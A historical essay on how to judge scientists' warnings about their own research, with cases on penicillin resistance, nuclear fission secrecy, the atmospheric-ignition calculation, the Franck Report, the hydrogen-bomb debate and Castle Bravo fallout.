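# The track record of scientists who raised alarms about their own research

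## What counts as an alarm from inside a field, and how to judge it

Scientists have warned several times that research in their own field could do serious harm. Physicists warned about nuclear fission in the 1930s and 1940s, molecular biologists about recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms) in the 1970s, and computer scientists about artificial intelligence (AI) from the 1950s onward. Some warnings led to a moratorium, which is an agreed or ordered stop, usually temporary, to a defined kind of research. Others led to guidelines, secrecy or nothing. Some of the feared harms occurred, some never did, and it is not yet known whether others will.

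This history is now practically useful because people who build the most capable AI systems, or used to build them, warn that the technology could lead to catastrophe. In *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, AI Impacts looked for precedents and found only a handful. The lessons we draw from them depend on which cases we include and what we mean by calling a warning right.

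### Which warnings count

An insider alarm is a warning, from people who do a line of research or closely related work, that the research could cause serious harm beyond the laboratory. A bacteriologist who warns about a virologist's experiments qualifies as an insider, but a novelist does not. A chemist who tells colleagues that a reagent may explode is doing ordinary safety work, because the danger is confined to the laboratory.

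Finally, the warning has to appear in a letter, paper or speech dated before anyone knew the outcome. This rules out scientists who first claimed in their memoirs that they had known all along. It also leaves out researchers who quietly dropped a dangerous project and told nobody, so the record leans toward alarms that somebody chose to make public.

These rules exclude some famous warnings. Rachel Carson, the biologist and writer whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about DDT and other pesticides, did not develop pesticides or make her career studying them. Excluding her is not a judgment on the quality of her case. Insiders know unpublished results and can guess what the next experiment will be. Raising an alarm also tends to delay their work or lose them funding, although some may benefit too, since an alarm about a field draws attention to its power. Their warnings are therefore a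 different kind of evidence from a campaign that starts outside the field, and a count that mixed the two would not measure the track record of scientists who warned about their own research.

Other writers define the category differently. Rozell (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, defines his subject as "research that faces public opposition because of real or perceived harm to society". This definition includes research that offends people without endangering them, and excludes hazards that worry specialists but get no public attention. AI Impacts includes only harms that threaten the whole world, but it is less strict about who raises the alarm, since one of its cases began with worried members of the public.

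### Two verdicts instead of one

Calling a scientist "vindicated" combines two judgments. The hazard verdict is about whether the feared harm proved real, and it can be "borne out", "not borne out", or "open". The response verdict is about whether people's response to the warning fitted the hazard as they later understood it, and it can be "too weak", "fitting", or "excessive".

A hazard can be real and the response to it still excessive. Bacterial resistance to antibiotics is a real hazard, and using fewer antibiotics should reduce it, but the gain may be small. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) uses surveillance data from 114 countries to estimate that if people took 10% less, there would be about 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, or 0.50% of all deaths from bacterial disease. In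 sub-Saharan Africa, where the risk of dying from bacterial disease is highest, the share was 0.34%. If a government severely rationed antibiotics in a region where many patients still cannot get them, more people could die from untreated infections than would be saved from resistant ones.

A response can also be fitting when the fear turns out to be mistaken. In 1999, press reports suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists for a report. According to AI Impacts, the committee argued in part that cosmic rays constantly bombard the moon without destroying it. The check took little more than a few physicists' time, and a check that easy is fitting even when it finds no danger, because without it nobody would know the fear was mistaken.

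The response verdict uses later knowledge, so it can be unfair to people who acted sensibly on what they knew. Whether a warning was reasonable depends instead on the evidence available when someone made it. Suppose a precaution has drawbacks of size *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H* that has probability *p*. The precaution is worth taking if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *p* is one in twenty, a harm more than twenty times as large as the drawbacks justifies the precaution, even though nineteen of every twenty such warnings will prove false. Paul Berg, the biochemist who chaired the committee behind the recombinant DNA pause of 1974, took roughly this view in 2007. He said he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that without data "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach".

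This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone who makes *H* large enough can justify almost any precaution with a tiny *p*. A reasonable warning therefore needs some basis for its *p*, such as an experiment, a calculation, or at least a mechanism that other specialists cannot dismiss. The same arithmetic means that warnings can be good advice even if few of them come true, so the share that came true is limited evidence of whether they were reasonable.

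### Heeded warnings and hindsight

If people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the person who gave the warning looks mistaken. This is the prevention paradox, in a loose sense that spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had used the phrase more narrowly. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains that he meant a measure can do a population a great deal of good while offering little to each person who takes part.

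*Mechanics of pandemics* explains how the looser version works. If a disease sends many of its victims to hospital, hospitals overflow while infections are still rare. A government that wants to protect hospitals therefore has to act early and keep infections even rarer. Few people then know anyone who is ill, so more effective control means people see less of the threat that justified it.

The paradox also excuses every failed alarm, since a warner can always credit the precautions when the catastrophe never arrives. An assessor can test this claim by looking for cases where nobody took those precautions. A country may have stayed out of the moratorium, rules may have lapsed while the work went on, or somebody may have deliberately run the feared experiment behind physical barriers. Sometimes a similar process has long occurred in nature, as when cosmic rays strike the moon. The hazard was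 not borne out if no harm appeared in these cases either, but the precautions deserve credit if harm appeared only where they were missing. Without such a comparison, the hazard verdict is "open".

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. After a disaster, a vague worry in an old letter reads like a forecast, and the people who ignored it look negligent. Even a careful warning looks like panic if no disaster follows. The remedy is to list what the warner predicted at the time, in their own words, and how they expected it to come about, then compare each item with what happened. A well-known warning about penicillin looks rather different when checked this way.

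### A worked case: Fleming on penicillin

Alexander Fleming, the bacteriologist who discovered penicillin in 1928, shared the 1945 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, who had made it usable as a drug. Most of his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), tells the story of the discovery, but near the end he added "one note of warning" about giving patients too little of the drug. Overdose was not a worry, he said, because penicillin was practically non-poisonous, but microbes exposed to concentrations too weak to kill them could become resistant. This was easy to bring about in the laboratory and had occasionally happened in the body.

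Fleming then imagined a time when anyone could buy penicillin in a shop. In his example, Mr. X takes some for a sore throat, enough to make his streptococci resistant but too little to kill them. He infects his wife, who gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works. Fleming held Mr. X responsible and concluded, "If you use penicillin, use enough." He had said much the same to the *New York Times* that June, according to *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting*.

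Fleming's warning is a mild insider alarm, since he asked nobody to stop anything. It meets the condition about dates only narrowly. Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini (2026) show in *The Silent Pandemic* that resistance was already known by 1945. Chain and Edward Abraham had identified a bacterial enzyme that inactivates penicillin in 1940, before the drug was in general use. In 1942 Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon documented resistant staphylococci in hospital patients. Sulfonamides, an older class of drugs, were failing in more than 30% of gonorrhoea cases by 1944. Nobody yet knew whether resistance to penicillin would remain a curiosity or become a widespread threat to patients. The same evidence makes Fleming's warning clearly reasonable for its date.

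The first evidence on Fleming's warning came within three years of his lecture. Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at Hammersmith Hospital in London, found very few penicillin-resistant staphylococci in patients' samples from before 1944. Between April 1946 and June 1947 the resistant share rose from 12.5% to 38%, and in 1948 she reported 59%. Orsini and colleagues introduce these figures by saying that Fleming's predictions soon came true, but they stop quoting the lecture just before the passage about Mr. X, which is the part Fleming got wrong.

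He picked the wrong microbe, because *Streptococcus pyogenes*, the most common bacterial cause of sore throats, still has no confirmed case of clinical resistance to penicillin. In *Identification of Streptococcus pyogenes isolates with reduced beta-lactam susceptibility*, Amusin, Simons and colleagues (2026) examined 902 samples from children with sore throats in four US cities and found gene variants associated with reduced susceptibility in 25. Stopping the variant strains they tested took about 1.5 to 2 times the usual concentration of penicillin, which is still below the threshold for resistance.

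He was also mostly wrong about the route. Llewelyn, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in *The antibiotic course has had its day*, distinguish two ways in which treatment breeds resistance:

- **Target selection** is Fleming's version. Resistant mutants arise among the bacteria that are making the patient ill, survive a weak treatment and pass to the next person. This does happen, for example in tuberculosis and gonorrhoea.
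- **Collateral selection** acts on bystanders. Many species live harmlessly in the gut or on the skin and cause disease only when they get somewhere they should not be. When a patient takes an antibiotic for any reason, it kills the susceptible bystanders and leaves room for resistant ones, which can cause an infection later. They spread between healthy carriers, and their resistance genes can pass to other species.

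Llewelyn and colleagues consider collateral selection the main driver of the resistance that now threatens patients, and Jamrozik and Heriot (2022), in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, agree. Barber's findings fitted this explanation better than Fleming's did. She linked the rise in resistance at Hammersmith to the spread of a few resistant strains inside the hospital, and she later found that nurses starting work on the wards quickly began to carry resistant bacteria in their noses. Careless buyers are not usually the cause either, because in most health systems patients need a prescription to get antibiotics. Jamrozik and Heriot report that almost a third of prescriptions outside hospitals bring the patient no benefit.

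The mistake about the route mattered because it came with a remedy. The advice to "use enough" contributed to the instruction to finish the course, which the World Health Organization (WHO) was still giving patients in 2016. The reasoning was that dead bacteria cannot evolve. But *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* points out that heavy treatment also increases the advantage of any resistant bacteria already present. For the bystander species that pose the greatest threat, Llewelyn and colleagues found no clinical trial in which shorter treatment raised the risk of resistance. In trials on hospital-acquired pneumonia, shorter treatment worked as well as longer treatment and led to less resistance.

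Even so, the evidence supports Fleming's warning about the harm. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, 2024) estimates deaths in 204 countries and territories in two ways. It puts deaths *attributable* to resistance, meaning people who would have lived if their infections had responded to the drugs, at 1.14 million in 2021. Deaths *associated* with resistance came to 4.71 million, which includes the first group and everyone else who would have lived if they had had no infection at all. The paper forecasts 1.91 million attributable deaths a year by 2050. All of these numbers come from models that fill in missing data for some countries, and they may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, in which resistance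 accounted for a far larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than models had suggested.

Fleming's warning therefore counts as borne out on the hazard. He predicted that infections would stop responding to treatment, spread to other people and kill them. That happened, though mostly by a route he had not described.

The response was too weak. A 1959 WHO meeting on resistance failed to agree even on a definition, and the organisation did not take on coordinating surveillance. Its global action plan came in 2015, seventy years after the lecture. In a 2026 WHO review of 183 countries, nearly nine in ten had a national plan, but only 42 countries said that they had financed, carried out and monitored theirs, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). The advice to finish the course also counts as too weak a response,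 because a campaign against the wrong cause leaves the hazard in place or adds to it.

The benefit of a stronger response would have depended on what it involved. Singer and colleagues link a 10% cut in antibiotic use to 38,000 fewer deaths a year, only about 3% of the deaths attributable to resistance. The GBD collaborators see far more potential in better treatment of severe infections and wider access to antibiotics, which they forecast could avert 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050.

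## Nuclear fission: secrecy, a doomsday calculation and the forecast of an arms race, 1933–1946

Fleming gave his warning after other bacteriologists had already seen resistance in patients, but the physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933, before anyone knew of a reaction that could power one. Szilard, a Hungarian, had left Berlin for England that year, soon after Hitler took power. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction and wanted to keep the idea secret.

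Two more alarms came from inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that turned this idea into a bomb. In 1942 some of its physicists feared that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. In June 1945 a group in Chicago warned that an unannounced atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race.

### Why the number of neutrons mattered

A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel it and it can get inside. In a few heavy elements this causes fission, in which the nucleus splits in two and releases a great deal of energy. If the split also releases neutrons, they can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, and so on.

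Each fission releases an average of ν neutrons, and a share *f* of them cause another fission. The rest escape through the surface or enter nuclei that absorb them without splitting. Each generation of fissions is therefore *k* = ν × *f* times as large as the one before. Since *f* cannot be more than 1, the reaction cannot grow if ν is 1 or less, however the material is arranged. If ν is 2.5, the reaction can lose almost 60% of its neutrons and still grow. In a bomb, eighty generations at *k* = 2 take less than a millionth of a second and split about 2 × 10²⁴ nuclei, or nearly a kilogram of uranium.

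Fission released enough neutrons to make a bomb conceivable, but building one was still hard because more than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. The Manhattan Project needed years to separate enough of the rarer uranium-235 and to make plutonium, an artificial element, as an alternative.

### Szilard asks for silence

Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. According to Physics Today (1976), British scientists suspected him of wanting money and found secrecy alien because they relied on open criticism to catch mistakes. Szilard was still looking for an element that would work and had not reached uranium when he heard in New York in January 1939 that physicists and chemists in Europe had discovered its fission.

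Nobody had yet measured ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission. Enrico Fermi, who had just moved from Italy to Columbia University, thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

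On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was well placed to make the measurement. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He wanted physicists in Britain, France and the United States to discuss the subject privately, and to publish nothing if the neutrons were found.

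Szilard and Fermi found the neutrons within weeks. On 17 March they met in Washington with Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré, to decide whether to publish. Szilard and Teller were against it, while Fermi was in favour but agreed to go with the majority. Then they learned that Joliot's group had already published its first evidence of the neutrons. Szilard's allies asked the group to withhold further results. Joliot answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since the American press already had news of similar work. On 22 April his group reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons.

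That figure was somewhat high; the historian of physics Spencer Weart gives two or three, still enough for an explosion. He also writes that Joliot's team fully understood the possible consequences when they planned the measurement, so naivety does not explain their decision to publish. Each group could see that its own silence would achieve little if another group published first.

Governments soon heard about it. Two days after the April paper, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of a nuclear explosive. In August Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write. The letter, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, cites Joliot's results alongside those of Fermi and Szilard. Szilard had failed to keep the neutron count from Germany and was now trying to use it to persuade the United States to move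 first. In a draft memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1960), he recalled that a government committee met in October 1939 and promised $6,000 for graphite, but that by February he had heard nothing more.

### What secrecy achieved from 1940

The graphite was for a reactor. Slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite is cheap, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Szilard found that pure graphite absorbed few enough to work. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked them not to publish the absorption value, and Fermi reluctantly agreed.

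In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, withheld a letter on getting atomic energy from uranium-238 after asking Szilard whether he should. A committee of American scientists then began to screen papers before journals printed them. After researchers at the University of California discovered plutonium that winter, they sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, which held the details back until after the war (Inference, 2021). The screening began too late to stop researchers at the same laboratory from announcing the neighbouring element, neptunium, in June 1940.

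The best evidence that this silence hindered Germany comes from graphite research. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got a value that seemed to rule it out as a moderator, but his sample contained impurities. Szilard knew that traces of boron would spoil the result and had pressed his suppliers about them. If Columbia had published its value, German physicists would have seen that Bothe's was wrong. Instead they relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs and bombers later put out of action.

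This probably delayed the German reactor programme, but it is doubtful that it prevented a German bomb. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, soon pointed to the impurities, but the army's weapons office still preferred heavy water because sufficiently pure graphite looked expensive. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* attributes the weakness of the whole German project to its scientists' doubts that they could deliver a weapon in time to affect the war. Germany spent the money on the V-2 rocket instead.

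Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through Western journals early in 1942 for responses to his own work on fission. He found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that they were building a bomb, and in April wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter shows that sudden censorship can reveal the work it is meant to hide, but Flyorov probably made less difference than Soviet spies did. Agents in London had sent Moscow a British government study of the bomb in the autumn of 1941, several months before he wrote.

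Szilard's alarm about the hazard was borne out. He predicted a chain reaction and bombs that would use it, and the two that the United States dropped in August 1945 killed at least 150,000 people. The outcome he feared most, a German bomb, did not happen. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) compared about twenty attempts to head off a distant threat and scored Szilard highest, at 7.24 out of 10, just ahead of early action on antibiotic resistance. These scores are rough, since a researcher spent only half an hour on most cases. The survey also wrongly dates the first penicillin-resistant bacteria to more than twenty years after Fleming's lecture; they were already common in Barber's hospital by 1948.

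The response was too weak. Scientists agreed to keep quiet a year after the number of neutrons released in fission had reached the governments Szilard wanted to keep it from. Even if they had all agreed in 1939, they might have gained only some months, because physicists in Leningrad, whom Szilard had not approached, were measuring the same neutrons that spring.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

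In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a few theorists in Berkeley. Teller was already wondering whether the heat of a fission bomb could make the nuclei in a tank of heavy hydrogen join and release energy, a process called fusion. This idea led to the hydrogen bomb. He then asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each fusion heated its surroundings enough to cause more, the reaction would spread around the planet.

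Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan, where Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the project's Chicago laboratory, was on holiday. Hans Bethe, later head of theory at Los Alamos, stayed behind and did the calculations. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing the other two. Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who worked through it in more detail.

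The fullest surviving version is LA-602, a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose that heat. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose one that made ignition look easier.

1. They began with the most dangerous reaction. Nitrogen nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen, the other main ingredient of air. Two of them can turn into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The physicists assumed that every reaction released this much, although many would release less.

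2. Next came the rate of heating. Nuclei repel each other, so slow ones fuse only by quantum tunnelling, which becomes very rare at low energies. For faster ones, the physicists assumed that every collision led to fusion, with each nucleus presenting a target of 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, roughly its full size. If *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, σ the target area, *v* the relative speed and *Q* the energy per reaction, each nucleus contributes ½*n*σ*vQ* per second. At very high temperatures this comes to about 0.42√*T* MeV per microsecond. *T* is the temperature in MeV, and 1 MeV corresponds to almost 12 billion degrees.

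3. Then they worked out the loss. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes without heating the next layer of air enough to keep the reaction going.

4. Dividing the loss by the gain gave what they called the safety factor. If it is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures but shrinks as the air gets hotter. At its lowest, just above 10 MeV, it is about 1.6.

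5. Finally, they asked whether any bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller fireball would lose its energy to the cold air outside. To heat a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all its energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb split about one kilogram.

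The safety factor is as low as 1.6 only at more than 100 billion degrees, and only if each of the pessimistic guesses is right. In a public article that March, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around a bomb at about one million degrees. Konopinski and his colleagues also found that in very large fireballs, X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

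Bethe reached the same conclusion in his article by considering stars. The centre of an ordinary star is about twenty times as hot as the air near a bomb and contains the same elements as air and water. Even there, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon takes millions of years to use up the carbon, so it is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. A star stays hot because its radiation takes a long time to escape, whereas a small pocket of hot air or water loses its heat almost at once. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence because astronomers' figures for the inside of stars were themselves theoretical.

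Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and this was the calculation's weak point. LA-602 ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental basis. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to make the measurement, without telling the physicists who used it why anyone wanted the data. The physicists found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, so their guess had been cautious.

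### Three in a million, or impossible?

The public learned of the scare in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton in a Sunday magazine. In a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in one million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. AI Impacts calculates that a risk of that size, with the world population of 1945, equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

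In 1976 Bethe rejected the figure: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. There is some reason to doubt Buck's account, since many of the lines it gives Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, as Nautilus points out. But AI Impacts notes that Compton lived for three years after the article and never disputed it. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations. The method in LA-602 could not have produced such a number, because it yields a ratio of energies, not a probability.

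Bethe was right that ignition was not a matter of chance. The properties of nitrogen determine whether air can burn this way, and it cannot. The only probability the physicists of 1945 could sensibly estimate was the chance that they had made a mistake. Teller accepted as much in a letter to Fermi that October, writing that the risk had been greater at Trinity because their conclusions had then rested on longer extrapolations. Bethe was more careful at the time than in 1976. According to Time, he told a Senate committee shortly after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

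The atmosphere did not ignite, although the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries went on to explode hundreds of bombs in the air, one of them more than 2,000 times as powerful as Trinity. The case is unusually clear because precautions cannot explain the outcome.

The response was appropriate. A few theorists spent a modest amount of time on the question and answered it well before the test, without delaying the work. Physicists later handled fears about particle colliders in much the same way. The decision is harder to defend as a model, because a handful of people made it in secret on behalf of everyone else. If the calculation had left a real doubt, nobody outside the project could have objected.

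### The Franck Report

By 1945 the Chicago laboratory had solved most of its own problems, and its scientists had time to think about the postwar world. According to CERN Courier, they tried to tell policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret and that any country with the right material could build one. A committee of seven put this argument in writing on 11 June 1945, five weeks before Trinity. Its chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, and Szilard was a member.

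The Franck Report argued that the United States could not protect its lead by secrecy or by buying up the world's uranium. Safety would require an international agreement based on trust, which a surprise attack on Japan would destroy. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. Without an agreement, they wrote, the arms race would be on "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

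The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after Trinity and almost exactly when Franck's committee had said it could. Few official forecasts were as accurate. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had spoken of about twenty years, and in July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

They may have been right partly by luck. They reasoned that competent physicists anywhere could retrace the steps, and there is good evidence for that. In the autumn of 1945, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who opposed scientific secrecy, set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish it, as recounted in Physics Today. But the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the American plutonium design, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed to Moscow. Without Fuchs, the test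 would probably have come a year or two later, still closer to Franck's forecast than to Groves's.

The longer forecast was less accurate. Ten years after the report, the Soviet Union had about 200 nuclear warheads and the United States had more than 2,000. The Soviet stockpile did not match the American one in number until the 1970s.

The hazard verdict is borne out, because the committee predicted an arms race and one followed roughly on the schedule they gave. They also feared that the race would end in the sudden destruction of cities on both sides. That has not happened, but it still could, since thousands of warheads remain in service.

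The response was too weak. Within a week of the report, a panel of four senior scientists, including Compton, Fermi and Oppenheimer, advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without holding one first. After the war, many project scientists campaigned for international control of atomic weapons. That effort failed, as Weart records, although they won civilian control of atomic energy in the United States in 1946. A demonstration might not have changed much, since Stalin's physicists had been working on a bomb since 1943 and he had little reason to trust an American offer. But the governments did not seriously try for an agreement until June 1946, when each side already suspected the other of wanting to keep or get the bomb for itself.

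## Hydrogen bombs and fallout, 1949–1963

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, as early as the Franck Report had said it could. The test started an argument in Washington over whether to build a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which Edward Teller had wanted since 1942. In October 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against it. The government went ahead anyway, and the tests that followed led to a second alarm, about radioactive fallout. Andrei Sakharov, who was designing hydrogen bombs for the Soviet Union, was one of the people who raised it.

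### Why the yield has no ceiling

In a fission bomb, too much uranium or plutonium in one place starts a chain reaction by itself. Designers have to keep the material apart or spread out until firing, and this gets harder as they add more. This limits fission bombs to roughly half a megaton, the energy of half a million tons of TNT. Trinity released about 0.02 megatons.

A hydrogen bomb adds fusion to fission, mainly by fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only when a fission bomb heats and compresses them, so any amount of fuel can sit safely beside the fission bomb until it goes off. Once designers have solved ignition, as the General Advisory Committee (1949) explained, they can keep adding deuterium, which is cheap. The energy and the radioactive products grow in proportion. The bomb's size is limited only by what can carry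 it, and a ship can carry far more than an aircraft.

Tritium is scarce, so later designs made it during the explosion. Their fuel was a solid compound of deuterium and lithium. A neutron that hits a lithium-6 nucleus produces tritium, which fuses with deuterium and releases another neutron.

### The advice of October 1949

None of the eight committee members at the meeting would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They objected that a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones could only be used to destroy whole populations. They gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years, and in the same report they called for more atomic weapons for battlefield use. They disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the hydrogen bomb.

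Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard president James Conant, signed the majority annex. They wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb, which "might become a weapon of genocide". They did not think the possibility of a Russian hydrogen bomb justified building one, because American work would not deter the Russians and the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals.

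Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. They used stronger language than the majority, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could perfect the bomb without a test, which other countries would probably detect from a distance.

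Teller thought the Soviet Union would build the hydrogen bomb if it could be built, and that the United States must not come second. He also argued, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1950, that scientists' job was to find out what the laws of nature allow, and that others should decide whether to build or use the bomb.

He was right about the Soviet Union, where a group of physicists in Moscow had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) dates Sakharov's recruitment to that year. By the time Oppenheimer's committee met, the group already had the idea of layering fusion fuel with uranium and of using lithium. On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that the American work would go ahead. According to an official who was there, Truman had asked his advisers whether the Russians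 could do it, and they had said yes.

The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device, of 10.4 megatons, in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb with some fusion in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The committee had therefore been right about the weapon's power and how long it would take to develop, but wrong to doubt that the Russians would have one within a decade. Smaller hydrogen bombs later became the standard warhead on both sides, though the committee had seen no chance that they would be an economical alternative to fission bombs.

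It is still unclear whether the committee was right about the hazard. The committee most feared the slaughter of civilians on a vast scale, and no country has used a hydrogen bomb in war. That may be because the weapons deter attack or because of luck, and there is no alternative history for comparison.

The response was too weak, because nobody presented Fermi and Rabi's offer to Moscow. The offer would probably have failed. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on. But making the offer would have carried little risk. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that American fission bombs would have kept the United States safe even if it had waited for the Russians to move first.

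### Castle Bravo

Fermi and Rabi had also warned that radioactivity from the bomb would make large areas unfit to live in, and this part of the warning came true within five years. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a lithium-fuelled device called Castle Bravo on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons, when planners had expected about 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

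Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject the usual explanation for Castle Bravo's unexpectedly high yield, which is that the designers overlooked lithium-7. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the share of lithium-6 in the fuel as 40%. The designers supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as nearly inert, although fast neutrons can turn it into tritium too. But when Los Alamos, where Bates and Chadwick work, ran its modern weapon codes on the problem, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and Livermore's codes gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the 1954 calculations misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, but few records survive and the real cause may never be known.

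People were hurt mainly because of how the test was planned, not because the yield was underestimated, which makes the harm harder to excuse. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, found that the designers had told the test's scientific leaders two weeks earlier that 15 megatons was possible, though unlikely. They also reject the official claim of 1954 that the wind had shifted, since the important winds were within about 10 degrees of the forecast. Even at the expected yield, the cloud would have been wide enough to reach inhabited atolls. The scientists had also put the device on a reef instead of a barge in deep water because they wanted instruments around it, so the cloud was full of pulverised coral that soon fell back to the surface.

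Fallout reached the people of Rongelap, about 180 kilometres away, within hours. That afternoon a radiation recorder on nearby Rongerik went off its scale. The commanders doubted the reading because a survey aircraft had reported clean air there, but the aircraft had not flown near the island. Their orders for new surveys were delayed in a ship's radio room for about twelve hours. The navy evacuated Rongelap two days after the test and Utirik, farther east, the day after that. In all it moved 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen.

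Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land estimated in *American Scientist* (2006) that people on Rongelap received an external dose of about 2 grays, half the dose that kills almost half of those exposed. The islanders suffered skin burns and hair loss, and they could not go home until 1957. The fallout also hit 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat, the Fukuryu Maru. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver disease that the radiation may have aggravated. In *Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands*, Simon, Bouville and colleagues project that all the American tests in the area would cause about 170 cancers among more than 25,000 Marshallese, in addition to about 10,600 that would have occurred anyway.

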